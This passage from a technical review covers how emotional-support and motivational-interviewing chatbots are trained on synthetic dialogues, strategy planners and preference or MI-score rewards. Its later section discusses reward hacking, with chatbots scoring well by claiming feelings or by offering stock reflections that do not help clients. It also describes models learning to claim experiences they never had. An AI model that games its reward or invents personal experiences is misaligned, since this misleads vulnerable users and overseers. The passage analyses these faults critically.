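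The researchers took 1,520 dialogues from CPsyCounD and 520 from PsyDTCorpus and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as motivational interviewing (MI). The prompt gave GPT-4 a role and an aim, the four tasks of MI (engaging the person, focusing on a topic, evoking reasons for change, and planning), the main techniques, the conversion steps, guiding principles and a sample output. The researchers then reviewed the results and removed replies that were irrelevant, incoherent, unsafe or clearly at odds with MI. They used 2,000 of the 2,040 dialogues for training and 40 for testing.

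Generating the dialogues with GPT-4 is quick and cheap, and it suits some of the material well. In one example, a client under pressure smokes more than he wants to and would like to quit but fears withdrawal, which is the kind of ambivalence motivational interviewing is meant to address. But the source datasets cover counselling in general, and GPT-4 had the same instructions for every dialogue. If a client has only lost someone, GPT-4 must find a change for them to pursue or invent one. Because it wrote whole new dialogues, it could also make the client's lines fit the method, as well as the counsellor's.

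The source dialogues were not transcripts either. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes how CPsyCounD was made by turning written counselling reports into notes, and the notes into dialogues. GPT-4 generated PsyDTCorpus by imitating the styles of particular counsellors for clients with assigned personalities, according to Xue, Tu and colleagues in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026). Hu and colleagues' training data therefore consists of a model's rewrites of model-written dialogues, chosen partly because GPT-4 rated them highly for authenticity.

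The conversion also seems to have shortened the dialogues. Based on the average lengths in the two source datasets, the mixture should average about 10 exchanges per dialogue, but the converted dialogues average 8. The 30 real MI sessions that Hu and colleagues used for comparison average 58, although a few very long ones raise that figure.

Hu and colleagues report 57 words per turn for the client and 29 for the counsellor in their training data, but the two columns are probably swapped. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmoTrace*, counted words in the same two source datasets and found that the counsellor says more, by about 50 words to 30 in CPsyCounD and 58 to 32 in PsyDTCorpus. Hu and colleagues' trained models write replies of 44 to 52 words, which also suggests that the counsellor's turns are the longer ones. In the real sessions, the two sides spoke about equally, with 24 words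 per turn for the counsellor and 21 for the client, so a model trained on these dialogues learns MI from a counsellor who talks too much.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a small corpus built through GPT-4 may lack authenticity and fail to generalise, and want to use more real MI sessions in future training. Their models came close to human counsellors on several MITI scores but made fewer complex reflections. They suggest that models learn the language of MI from fine-tuning more easily than its deeper listening.

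### Letting a model write both sides

For *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs* (2023), Zheng, Liao and colleagues prepared 87 seed dialogues from existing datasets and web pages, covering 36 situations, and had ChatGPT write both sides of about 1,000 new ones. The new dialogues then replaced the seeds as examples for the next round. The finished dataset, ExTES, has 11,177 dialogues and cost only about $210 in fees, or two cents per dialogue. Fewer than 10 per cent of the dialogues needed correction by hand.

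The best argument for this method is that it covers more situations. ExTES has 593 dialogues about the death of a loved one, a subject missing from the first version of ESConv. Student raters scored the generated dialogues about the same as the seed dialogues, slightly higher for helpfulness and slightly lower for the supporter's understanding. When students talked to two versions of the same small model, 51 per cent preferred the one trained on ExTES and 21 per cent preferred the one trained on ESConv, though the ExTES version was trained on about ten times as many dialogues.

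A large dataset can still be repetitive, however. *SweetieChat* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of dialogues within several datasets and found ExTES the least varied. To get more variety, it split the writing among three roles. One model played a help-seeker with an invented background, a second chose each strategy, and GPT-4o wrote the supporter's reply. The resulting dataset, ServeForEmo, varies more in wording than ESConv. But affirmation and reassurance make up 25 per cent of the supporter's messages in ServeForEmo, compared with 15 per cent in ESConv, even though the model choosing the strategies was fine-tuned on ESConv.

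Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus*, built the largest corpus that follows helping skills. They collected 22,341 questions with answers from YiXinLi, a Chinese counselling website, and used language models to screen out high-risk posts. GPT-4o then turned each question into a dialogue. According to their formula, it received the question and its description but not the counsellor's answer, so it wrote everything the supporter says. The prompt used chain-of-thought, a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The steps were the stages of exploration, comfort and action, with a strategy label on each supporter turn. The prompt also told GPT-4o to drop forum habits such as "hugs" and "dear".

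The result, HCoT-Corpus, has 211,473 labelled supporter turns. Three trained evaluators checked a sample of 200 dialogues and judged 90 per cent of the labels correct, agreeing with one another far more closely than Welivita and Pu's counsellors had. But the labels came from an older Chinese dataset and include none for asking questions, which Hill's exploration stage depends on.

Du and colleagues turned 450 of the questions into dialogues in three ways: with the full prompt, with only the three stages, and with an earlier prompt that used no counselling theory. GPT-5.2 scored each version from 0 to 10 on seven skills. For gathering information, the full prompt scored 2.27 and the three-stage prompt 7.52. The full prompt still had the higher total, 37.34 against 35.82, but only because it scored 3.54 for self-disclosure and the three-stage prompt scored 0.02. Without that skill, the three-stage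 prompt leads by 35.80 to 33.80. Human raters liked the full version best in 68 per cent of the groups they read, but its lead in their scores shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.6 when self-disclosure is left out. Much of the measured gain from adding Hill's skills therefore came from GPT-4o claiming experiences it never had.

The model that Du and colleagues fine-tuned on the corpus had the same gap. It scored 0.82 out of 10 for gathering information, although its standing instructions call for careful questioning.

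The table compares these datasets with the real MI sessions. The ESConv length comes from a later release of 1,300 dialogues, after Ye and colleagues had merged consecutive messages by the same person.

| Dialogues | Who wrote the supporter's side | Number | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Briefly trained crowdworkers | 1,053 | 11 |
| MI conversions | GPT-4, from model-written sources | 2,040 | 8 |
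| ExTES | ChatGPT | 11,177 | 9 |
| ServeForEmo | GPT-4o | 3,757 | 8 |
| HCoT-Corpus | GPT-4o | 22,341 | 9 |
| Real MI sessions | Human counsellors, speaking | 30 | 58 |

People take shorter turns when speaking than when writing, so the difference in content is smaller than the difference in length. Still, it is hard to fit three stages into nine exchanges without rushing the person.

### Learning the teacher's habits

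When a developer fine-tunes one model (the student) on text from another (the teacher), the student learns to predict the teacher's words, regardless of their labels. Suppose a woman writes, "My sister cleared out Mum's flat without telling me", and the teacher answers, "It sounds like you're feeling hurt and overwhelmed, and that's completely understandable." An annotator would correctly label this as a reflection of feelings, but it would suit a hundred other messages, and after thousands of similar examples the student will produce the same kind of reply. "She chose what to keep, and you weren't there" is also a reflection, but it is specific to what this woman wrote. Label accuracy, such as the 90 per cent in Du and colleagues' sample, doesn't measure this difference.

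GPT-4o also repeats patterns across whole conversations. The ten most common strategy sequences in HCoT-Corpus all start with a restatement followed by an interpretation, and all include self-disclosure. Du and colleagues read this regularity as a sign that GPT-4o kept to Hill's stages. But interpreting in the second reply leaves little room for exploration, which is Hill's first stage.

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) tests whether supporters in synthetic data respond to the person or follow a script. It compares eight synthetic corpora with ESConv on coupling, which is how much one speaker's behaviour depends on the other's after allowing for the stage of the conversation. All eight show weaker emotional coupling than ESConv, and six show weaker coupling in the choice of strategy. This is more worrying than a lack of variety, because a model trained on a corpus that uses every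 skill in sensible proportions can still learn to choose skills by the stage of the conversation instead of by what the person says.

The invented clients are part of the problem because they behave differently from real ones. *CounselTraj* (2026) finds that clients in synthetic data tend to tell most of their story at the start and then say less and less. They also give few short answers, and they express positive feelings and ask for advice more than real clients do. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the clients in their own corpus show little of the resistance and vagueness of real ones. They warn that their model may do worse with guarded users or people in crisis, and forbid its use in clinical services.

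Weng and colleagues tried to improve the help-seeker's side of the dialogue. In EmoTrace, a separate module steers the help-seeker's emotions through an initial shock, a turbulent period and a final integration, and the help-seeker has fixed habits of thought, such as a readiness to feel guilty. Two language models rated 100 of the 1,114 resulting dialogues higher for emotional change than samples from four other corpora, on a scale that Weng and colleagues designed. But the team kept only dialogues that passed through all three stages, so no help-seeker is still angry when the conversation stops. ESConv's filter similarly favours conversations that end well.

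Another remedy is to add a critic. In Xue and colleagues' system, one model checks each supporter turn against nine criteria and another rewrites the turns that fail. This can catch a reply that ignores the question, but a critic of the same kind as the model that wrote the dialogue may share its tendencies and miss the resulting errors.

A developer could fairly answer that the teacher's habits may be better than the crowdworkers'. Raters in Bai and colleagues' study did prefer GPT-4o's replies to those of ESConv's supporters, which is a good defence for single replies. But if the teacher is better, developers need a reason to train a weaker model on its output instead of just giving the teacher a good prompt. Cost is one reason, and keeping users' conversations on the developer's own machines is another. Neither reason requires the teacher to invent the clients. A developer could take the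 help-seeker's turns from people who consented, have a strong model write several candidate replies to each, and have a counsellor choose among them. The student would then at least learn to answer messages that a person wrote.

### Checks before training

Developers usually start with strategy balance. Liu and colleagues divided each conversation into fifths and found that questions were most common early and suggestions later, with affirmation steady throughout. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in ServeForEmo. A developer should plot the same curve, but a corpus in which every dialogue follows one script can also show this pattern. It helps to count the different strategy sequences and to compare what the supporter does after the person accepts a suggestion with what they do after the person rejects one. If the next strategy is the same in both cases, the corpus is teaching the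 chatbot to follow a fixed order regardless of how the person responds. If there are too few rejections to compare, the developer should add some.

A matching test can expose generic replies. The developer shows a reader one supporter reply and five help-seekers' messages, and asks which message the reply answers. Readers should choose correctly much more often than the one in five expected from guessing, except with replies like "Tell me more", which are meant to be general.

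Clinicians should then read a sample. Licensed clinicians did not review any of the synthetic corpora above before training. Zheng and colleagues used college students as reviewers, Du and colleagues used students of psychology or computer science, and Xue and colleagues used psychology postgraduates. Du and colleagues say that licensed therapists must check such data before anyone builds a service on it. The clinicians should see each reply in context and without its label, and say whether they would have wanted it at that moment. Two should read each sampled dialogue, because even trained counsellors often disagree. If they find no harmful reply in 200 random dialogues, as many as 1.5 per cent of the dialogues in the corpus could still contain one, which would be about 335 dialogues in HCoT-Corpus. They should therefore also search directly for the worst cases, such as replies to mentions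 of self-harm or violence. Automatic screening may have removed these subjects, in which case the model has had no training in them and needs separate provision.

Real transcripts also raise the issue of consent. ESConv's participants knew how the researchers would use their conversations, and an ethics board approved the study. People who posted on Reddit or YiXinLi were asking for help, and posting publicly doesn't mean they agreed to have their words used to train a chatbot. Hu and colleagues did not seek ethics review because their data was public and anonymised, citing a Chinese rule that allows this. The exemption may be legal, but someone with an unusual story may still be identifiable after their name is removed.

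Language models can also memorise parts of their training data and later reproduce them. Xue and colleagues combine two defences. In federated learning, each clinic trains its own copy of the model and sends only the changes to a central server, so transcripts never leave the building. With differential privacy, the clinic also limits the size of its changes and adds random noise before sending them. The amount of noise is

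$$\sigma = \frac{S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

where $S$ is the most that one clinic's changes can affect the result, $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget and $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the budget doubles the noise, which gives more privacy but a less accurate model. Xue and colleagues found that their method made it harder to tell whether a given conversation had been in the training data. They tested it on 5,700 generated dialogues, though, so nobody's real session was at stake.

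Noise limits what can leak, but it doesn't replace the client's agreement. Keeping the counsellor's words and generating new ones for the client, a common compromise, doesn't replace it either. *CounselTraj* examines one dataset built this way for privacy, in which the clients talk less and less as the session goes on, just as fully synthetic clients do. A service that wants real clients in its training data will have to ask them, and it should ask after the conversation, because during it a person in distress may feel that help depends on saying yes.

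## Training the model to choose and carry out a strategy

With labelled dialogues, a developer can train a model to choose a strategy first and then write a reply that carries it out. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, set out the task in this form, which most work on ESConv shares. As a formula:

$$P(s_t, y \mid x) = P(s_t \mid x)\,\prod_{i} P(y_i \mid x, s_t, y_{<i})$$

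Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $s_t$ is the strategy for the current turn, $y$ is the reply, $y_i$ is its $i$-th word and $y_{<i}$ are the words before it. The first factor is the probability of choosing the strategy, and the product is the probability of the wording, given that choice. In practice the model often writes the strategy's name and then the reply. What a language model has already written affects what it writes next, so the name influences the wording of the reply.

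Suppose a man opens with "Didn't get the job. That's four now." The model gives Affirmation and Reassurance a probability of 0.6 and Question a probability of 0.2. Under the first strategy it would write "You'll find something even better soon", and under the second "What happened at this last one?" If each of the six words in the reassurance has a probability of 0.6 and each of the six in the question 0.5, the probabilities of the replies given their strategies are about 0.047 and 0.016. Multiplying by the strategy probabilities gives about 0.028 and 0.003, so the model is about nine times as likely to produce this reassurance as this question.

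The reassurance is more fluent, but it is a bad reply because the supporter knows nothing yet about the man's search and so has no grounds for the prediction. Even if better training in wording raised the probability of each word to 0.7, the model would still reassure him six times out of ten. A model that always takes the most probable strategy, as some systems do, would never ask him anything. The developer has to change the first factor, the probability of each strategy.

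### Strategy preference bias

Kang and colleagues found that language models did badly on the first factor. They gave models 4,833 moments from ESConv and had them pick a strategy for the next message. The table shows how often the crowdworkers, GPT-4, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and Llama 2 (an open model from Meta) chose each strategy.

| Strategy | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
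|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Reflection of Feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Providing Suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Others | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

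GPT-4 chose the same strategy as the crowdworker 22 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. It reassured people in three cases out of five and almost never asked a question. This tendency to use a few strategies regardless of the situation is called strategy preference bias. It does the most harm in the exploration stage, when a supporter mainly needs to ask questions and restate what the person has said.

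To measure it, Kang and colleagues treat each disagreement as a contest. If the crowdworker asked a question and the model reassured, reassurance beat question. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method often used to rank sports teams, turns these results into a strength $p_i$ for each strategy, scaled so that the average is 1. The bias is the standard deviation of the eight strengths:

$$\mathcal{B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(p_i - 1)^2}$$

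A score of 0 means the model's errors don't lean towards any strategy. A model that used one strategy for everything would score about 2.6. ChatGPT scored 1.38, with a strength of 4.49 for Affirmation and Reassurance. A model that picked at random would also score about zero on a test set where all eight strategies were equally common, so a low score doesn't by itself show good judgement.

Asking ChatGPT to improve its own work made the bias worse. It rose to 1.60 when the model simply revised its reply, 1.53 when it criticised the reply before revising, and 1.56 when it described the person's state first. Putting four example conversations in the prompt lowered the bias to 0.82, but with more than eight it rose again because the model began to overuse the Others strategy. The lowest bias, 0.36, came from a strategy planner, a separate small model that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on ESConv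 to pick the strategy and pass it to ChatGPT. Some of that reduction came from training the planner on equal numbers of examples of each strategy. Examples may also explain part of Llama 2's advantage in the table, since it had two in its prompt and the other models had none.

It is less certain that bias made the replies poor. Raters scored 16.7 per cent of ChatGPT's ordinary replies below 3 out of 5. This fell to 8 per cent with the planner and 3.8 per cent with the crowdworker's own strategy, so a better choice of strategy did prevent bad replies. But average satisfaction hardly changed, at 3.92 with a randomly chosen strategy and 4.06 with the crowdworker's. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the self-criticised replies to the originals by about two to one, even though self-criticism had increased the bias. The bias measure seems to predict the worst replies better than typical ones.

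The models in that study date from 2023, so the 60 per cent figure is out of date. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement for *DecoupledESC* on two newer small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on ESConv reduced their bias scores from 2.17 and 1.03 to 0.31 and 0.26. The remaining bias had changed direction. In four random samples of the test data, the fine-tuned model asked more questions, made more suggestions and affirmed less than the crowdworkers.

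In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o also favoured questions when told to act as an MI counsellor. It asked more than three questions for every reflection, whereas counsellors in good sessions reflected slightly more often than they asked questions. Later models therefore still favour one strategy, but which one depends on the model, the prompt and the training. Kang and colleagues' method also requires a model to give each reply a single label, which Bai and colleagues suspected makes general-purpose models look worse than they are. Developers should measure the bias of the model they plan to use, on whole turns, rather than assume that it reassures too much.

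### Writing reasons before the reply

One way to improve the model's choice of strategy is to have it write out its reasons first. Prompting ChatGPT to describe the person's state had made its bias worse, but two later projects instead trained models on written-out reasons.

*ESCoT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to respond in five steps. The model names the person's emotion, what set it off and how the person interprets it, gives a reason for a strategy, and then writes the reply. ChatGPT wrote the training dialogues and the reasons, and people corrected the reasons. The researchers also added six skills from Hill's textbook, including summaries and immediacy, to the ESConv list of strategies.

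They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,195 of these examples, and three annotators rated 50 replies for empathy from 0 to 2. The model trained on all the steps averaged 1.71, against 1.42 for one trained to reply directly. A model that only gave a reason for its strategy scored 1.40. Also naming the emotion raised this to 1.66, so that step accounted for most of the gain. Replies fit the chosen strategy in 85 per cent of cases with all the steps, against 64 per cent with the reason alone.

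These are small differences on few replies, and the annotators agreed only fairly well. A written reason can also be wrong. In the researchers' own example, a person has a conflict with someone close. The chain's chosen strategy is Immediacy, "to provide immediate reassurance", and the supporter says this must be hard and offers support. Hill's immediacy means talking about the helping relationship itself, but in the chain the word means acting quickly, and the resulting reply would suit almost anyone.

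In *IntentionESC*, Zhang, Wang and Jin (2025) add the supporter's intention as a step before the choice of strategy. They adapted 12 intentions, such as helping the person express feelings or giving them hope, from a list that Hill and a colleague compiled for therapists, and linked each one to suitable strategies. Their model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, generates a description of the person's problem, feelings, needs and relationship with the supporter, followed by an intention, a strategy and a reply.

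At first the full chain scored below direct replies on empathy, informativeness and general quality. The model inferred intentions well but wrote replies that didn't carry them out. The researchers suspected that the long chain left it too little practice on the last steps, so they added training examples containing only a strategy and a reply. With these examples, the model ranked first for empathy and informativeness, though direct replies still scored higher on general quality, which covers fluency and coherence. It also ranked first or joint first for whole conversations, but annotators agreed on those judgments little more than by chance (kappas of 0.07 to 0.21 over 20 conversations).

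Another weakness of the training reasons is that GPT-4 inferred each intention from the strategy the crowdworker had already used. When a crowdworker gave advice too early, GPT-4 still supplied a sensible-sounding purpose for it, and the model learned that purpose as the reason to give advice at that point.

### Training choice and wording separately

Fine-tuning shows a model good replies but no bad ones. Preference optimisation supplies both. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss over pairs of replies:

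$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred reply more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the frozen copy does. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

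In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang and colleagues found that preference training barely helped when one model learned strategy and wording together. On Llama, the bias rose from 0.26 to 0.28, and the trained models relied heavily on questions. The researchers attribute this to preference pairs that mix strategy and wording. A rejected reply may use the right strategy in clumsy words or the wrong strategy in good words, so training against it also penalizes the part that was good.

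The formula only partly supports this explanation. If both replies in a pair use the same strategy, the probability of that strategy appears in both terms and cancels, so the loss doesn't penalize the strategy directly. But adding such pairs raised the bias from 0.22 to 0.29 on Llama and from 0.26 to 0.30 on Qwen. This is probably because the model uses shared parameters to choose a strategy and to word the reply, so training that changes the wording can also change which strategy it chooses.

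Zhang and colleagues trained one model to choose a strategy and another to write a reply that follows it. They collected bad examples from the output of their own fine-tuned models, and a language model sorted these by fault, guided by examples that three psychologists had annotated. The preferred side of each training pair was always the crowdworker's response. About 21,000 pairs with a badly chosen strategy trained the first model, and about 12,000 with a cold, generic or prematurely cheerful reply trained the second.

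This cut the bias on Llama to 0.15. GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model, rated the replies more empathetic than those from joint training (2.64 against 2.41 out of 5) but slightly less helpful (2.17 against 2.28). Three licensed psychology experts compared the two approaches directly and preferred the separately trained models for both empathy and helpfulness. But only 27 per cent of the replies were free of the faults the researchers set out to remove, about seven percentage points more than after ordinary fine-tuning. Since the crowdworker's reply is always the preferred one, the model can't learn to do better than the crowdworkers.

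### Planning for later turns

The best message now is sometimes the one that makes the next message better. A question may comfort nobody by itself, but the answer can show what the person needs. A value-based planner estimates this delayed benefit with the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$Q$ is the value of using strategy $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose advice earns 4 now but leads to a situation worth 2, while a question earns 3 and leads to a situation worth 5. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the advice is worth 5.8 and the question 7.5, so the planner chooses the question.

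Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate these values and pass the best strategy to a larger model. They tried two rewards. The imitation reward gave +1 to the crowdworker's strategy and −1 to a randomly chosen alternative. For the distillation reward, GPT-4 scored each choice from 0 to 5.

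The imitation planner matched the crowdworkers' strategies more often than the other planner did, 47 per cent of the time against 41. But people rated its replies lower for satisfaction, at 3.13 against 3.66 for the other planner and 3.30 for the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models. Accuracy at predicting ESConv strategies is therefore a poor training target, even though it is easy to compute.

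Such a planner learns from recorded conversations, which show only what followed the strategy the supporter used. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) simulates the alternatives. At each turn, an MI counsellor model writes several candidate replies, and the system continues the conversation from each one for five more steps, with GPT-3.5 playing the client. In a separate role, GPT-3.5 then scores every branch on two questionnaires. The replies that began the best and worst branches become a preference pair if the branches' scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation continues from the best reply. After each round, the researchers train the counsellor on the new pairs with DPO and repeat the process.

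The researchers started from Llama 2 7B without instruction training and ran seven rounds with 96 simulated clients who smoked or were obese. The average score rose from 3.45 to 3.98. Without the five extra steps, it peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and fell to 3.57 by the seventh. The difference between the two peaks is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although it is significant for the questionnaire about the relationship. Conversations also shortened from 44 turns to 34, which the researchers take as a sign of focus, but it could equally mean that the counsellor explored less.

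### Rewards from motivational interviewing

A further step is to score the counsellor on MI itself and train it to raise that score. The two main projects of 2026 differ in how directly they do this.

Yang and colleagues train MIThinker, a three-billion-parameter model, to write what a counsellor might be thinking, without using MI scores as a reward. A general model then writes the reply. Each thought covers the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and ends with a choice of MI technique. Counsellors don't record their thoughts, so GPT-4o reconstructed them from 110 demonstration sessions staged by actors. It wrote up to 20 possible thoughts behind each counsellor's reply. The researchers kept a thought if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer in meaning to the real one than it wrote without the thought.

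After fine-tuning on these thoughts, MIThinker went through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several thoughts for the same moment and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The reward is the sum of three parts: whether the thought covers every required item, whether it agrees with the reconstructed thoughts, and how a general-purpose reward model scores its reasonableness.

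With GPT-4o writing the replies, the ratio of reflections to questions rose from 0.28 to 1.17, close to the 1.28 of good human sessions. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning, which had already raised the ratio to 1.11. On the MITI scale for empathy, MIThinker scored 3.11, about halfway between poor human sessions (1.97) and good ones (4.19). It scored 3.14 for cultivating change talk, against 3.95 for good sessions. These scores don't support Yang and colleagues' description of the system's overall quality as comparable to that of good human counsellors.

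The results also depended on what would motivate the client. With GPT-4o writing the replies, 59 per cent of simulated clients became motivated to change when their reason was related to health, but only 13 per cent did when it was money. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to stay with common topics. This is a serious failing because motivational interviewing is meant to draw out a person's own reasons for change.

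Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) train on MI scores in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, although they use DPO, which is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A language model scores each of the coach's messages from 1 to 5 on three MITI dimensions: cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, and empathy. Before scoring, it identifies the client's state, such as ambivalent or emotional, and then labels each sentence with one of 17 functions. It identifies the state first because encouraging change talk suits an engaged client but may be premature for one who is upset.

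The labels for poor practice include reassurance, parroting, premature planning and unsolicited advice. A model trained on ESConv strategies would learn to offer reassurance such as "I believe you will get it", and later training on this reward would therefore discourage what it had learned.

Like Baruch and colleagues, Long and colleagues branch the conversation and add discounted later scores to the current score. A pair of messages enters the training data only if one is at least as good as the other on all three dimensions and better on at least one. This stops the coach from improving its change-talk score by lowering its empathy score.

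The researchers also train the simulated client, with the preferences reversed, so that it learns to say whatever makes the coach score badly. As the coach learns to handle one kind of resistance, the client moves on to another. To limit the risk of the client drifting into behaviour no real person would show, they keep it close to its original version throughout training. They report that this method produces better coaching with difficult clients than carefully prompting general models, fine-tuning alone, or training only one side. They also found that their scorer's preferences agreed strongly with those of people who ranked replies blind.

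### Satisfying the reward without helping

Training a model on a score makes it better at getting that score, which is useful only as long as higher scores reflect better counselling. Suppose a woman writes that her brother hasn't spoken to her since their father's funeral, and the model answers, "Part of you wants to call him, and part of you is afraid of what he'd say." This is a well-formed reflection of ambivalence and would score well, but she hasn't mentioned wanting to call him. If she corrects the model, it can reflect the correction and raise its score further. Twenty turns later, the transcript could have an excellent ratio of reflections to questions, and she might still not have said what happened at the funeral.

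The questionnaires that Baruch and colleagues used show how this could happen in training. The 17 statements about the relationship include "The therapist shared its feelings with me" and "The therapist let me know when it was happy or sad". The easiest way for a chatbot to score on these is to claim feelings, the same falsehood that chatbots learn from the self-disclosure in ESConv. Another statement raises the score if the therapist "took charge of the conversation", which MI counsellors try not to do. None of the 22 items on the two questionnaires measures whether the client voiced a new reason to change.

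Baruch and colleagues acknowledge this danger, known as reward hacking. They argue that using GPT-3.5 as both client and scorer is not the main source of risk, because GPT-3.5 never changes during training and any automatic scorer can be exploited. They add that its scores had correlated moderately with human ratings. Any automatic scorer can indeed be exploited, but that doesn't make this arrangement safe. A fixed scorer keeps making the same errors, so over seven rounds of training any wording it overrates can spread through the counsellor's replies. Using one model in both roles adds to the risk, because the simulated client may also respond too readily to phrases that the scorer overrates. The correlation with human ratings came from conversations before the counsellor had trained on the scores, so it may not hold for the replies that the training produced.

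Wang and colleagues' results include a small example of such a gap. GPT-4, which supplied the reward, rated the untuned Llama 3 8B above the crowdworkers, with averages of 3.66 and 3.01. People rated the crowdworkers higher, at 3.30 against 2.60 for Llama, though on a somewhat different mix of conversations. A planner that learns from GPT-4's scores learns that preference too. The planner still produced the best-rated replies in the study, so an imperfect reward can be useful, but it is hard to know when further training has stopped improving the replies and is improving only the score.

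Long and colleagues require a reply to do well on all three dimensions, which makes it harder for the chatbot to get a high reward with a poor reply. But a single model assigns all three scores, so if it mistakes a stock reflection for understanding, it may inflate all of them. Even accurate scores are based only on the conversation, so the reward doesn't reflect whether a client who talked eloquently about quitting smoking still smoked afterward.

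Developers can reduce the risk of the model exploiting its reward by evaluating it with a different scorer from the one used in training, and stopping when the training score keeps rising but the other doesn't. Counsellors should read some of the highest-scoring conversations, where exploitation will appear, as well as some of the lowest. If they can't tell from the chatbot's replies alone what the client's problem was, the reward needs changing.

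### Prompting a strong model instead

A much simpler alternative to all this training is to give a strong general model good instructions. Yang and colleagues compare the two approaches most directly. In the table, GPT-4o writes every reply except those of the human counsellors. CAMI, an earlier system from the same group, uses separate prompts to infer the client's state, explore topics, choose a technique and write the reply. Success means that a simulated client became motivated to change.

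| Method | Reflections per question | Success with 190 simulated clients | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of MI in the prompt | 0.28 | 31.5% | 1.6 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 0.30 | 33.2% | 2.9 |
| Prompt to choose a strategy first | 0.32 | 37.9% | 4.9 |
| CAMI | 0.76 | 53.1% | 32.8 |
| MIThinker | 1.17 | 46.8% | 4.8 |
| Good human sessions | 1.28 | – | – |

Simple prompts did little to stop GPT-4o from asking question after question. Elaborate prompting had the highest success rate, but it beat the small trained model by only about 12 clients and took seven times as long per turn. Running some of CAMI's steps in parallel would cut the delay to about 20 seconds, which is still a long wait. GPT-4o also played the clients and assigned the MITI scores, so a bias toward its own style could have affected every result.

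GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many newer general models reason before they answer without being prompted to. A small model that does the reasoning for them may well add less than it added to GPT-4o. But general reasoning ability doesn't guarantee good MI. A Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 asked even more questions per reflection than ordinary Llama 3 70B and did more of the talking.

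Most developers should start with a strong general model and a prompt that includes descriptions of the skills, a few examples and instructions on when to hold back advice. They should then measure which strategies the model uses in realistic conversations, and consider fine-tuning only if changing the prompt doesn't fix a specific fault. Some developers also let the model call each skill as a tool, which makes its choices easier to log.

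Fine-tuning a small model is still worthwhile where cost or privacy rules out a hosted model, or where the chatbot has to run on a phone without a connection. It also suits a service that needs the chatbot to behave the same way next year, since a company that hosts a general model may change or retire it. However, a small model handles unusual situations less well. If a user's problem isn't among the few that ESConv covers, the quality of the chatbot's response depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

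The two approaches also combine well. Kang and colleagues' planner had seven billion parameters and MIThinker has three billion, and both improved a much larger model that the researchers couldn't or didn't retrain. Correcting a small planner's bad choices takes little compute, and counsellors can check its decisions without reading the replies. But the planner should learn from choices that counsellors approved, because one trained on ESConv will learn to choose strategies as briefly trained crowdworkers did and will pass those choices on to the larger model.

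## Measuring whether the model uses the skills

A developer who has prompted or trained a chatbot to use counselling skills must still check whether it uses them. Scores used as the training reward can't establish this. The easiest separate check is to compare the chatbot's replies with those someone else wrote at the same points in the conversation.

### Matching another counsellor's words

BLEU and ROUGE are the usual scores for this comparison. BLEU-4 measures how many of the reply's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in a reference reply. ROUGE measures similar overlap using single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of words (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order (ROUGE-L). Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, where a good text has to carry the same content as the reference. A supporter can reply well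 in many ways, so a good reply may share few words with the reference.

Word overlap can strongly favour a reply that misreads the person. If the reference reply to the bereaved person who keeps cancelling on friends is "Going out feels like carrying on without her," a chatbot that writes "Going out feels like a waste without her" reuses six of the eight words but gets the meaning wrong. "Seeing friends would mean your life has moved on and hers hasn't" catches the meaning but reuses only one word.

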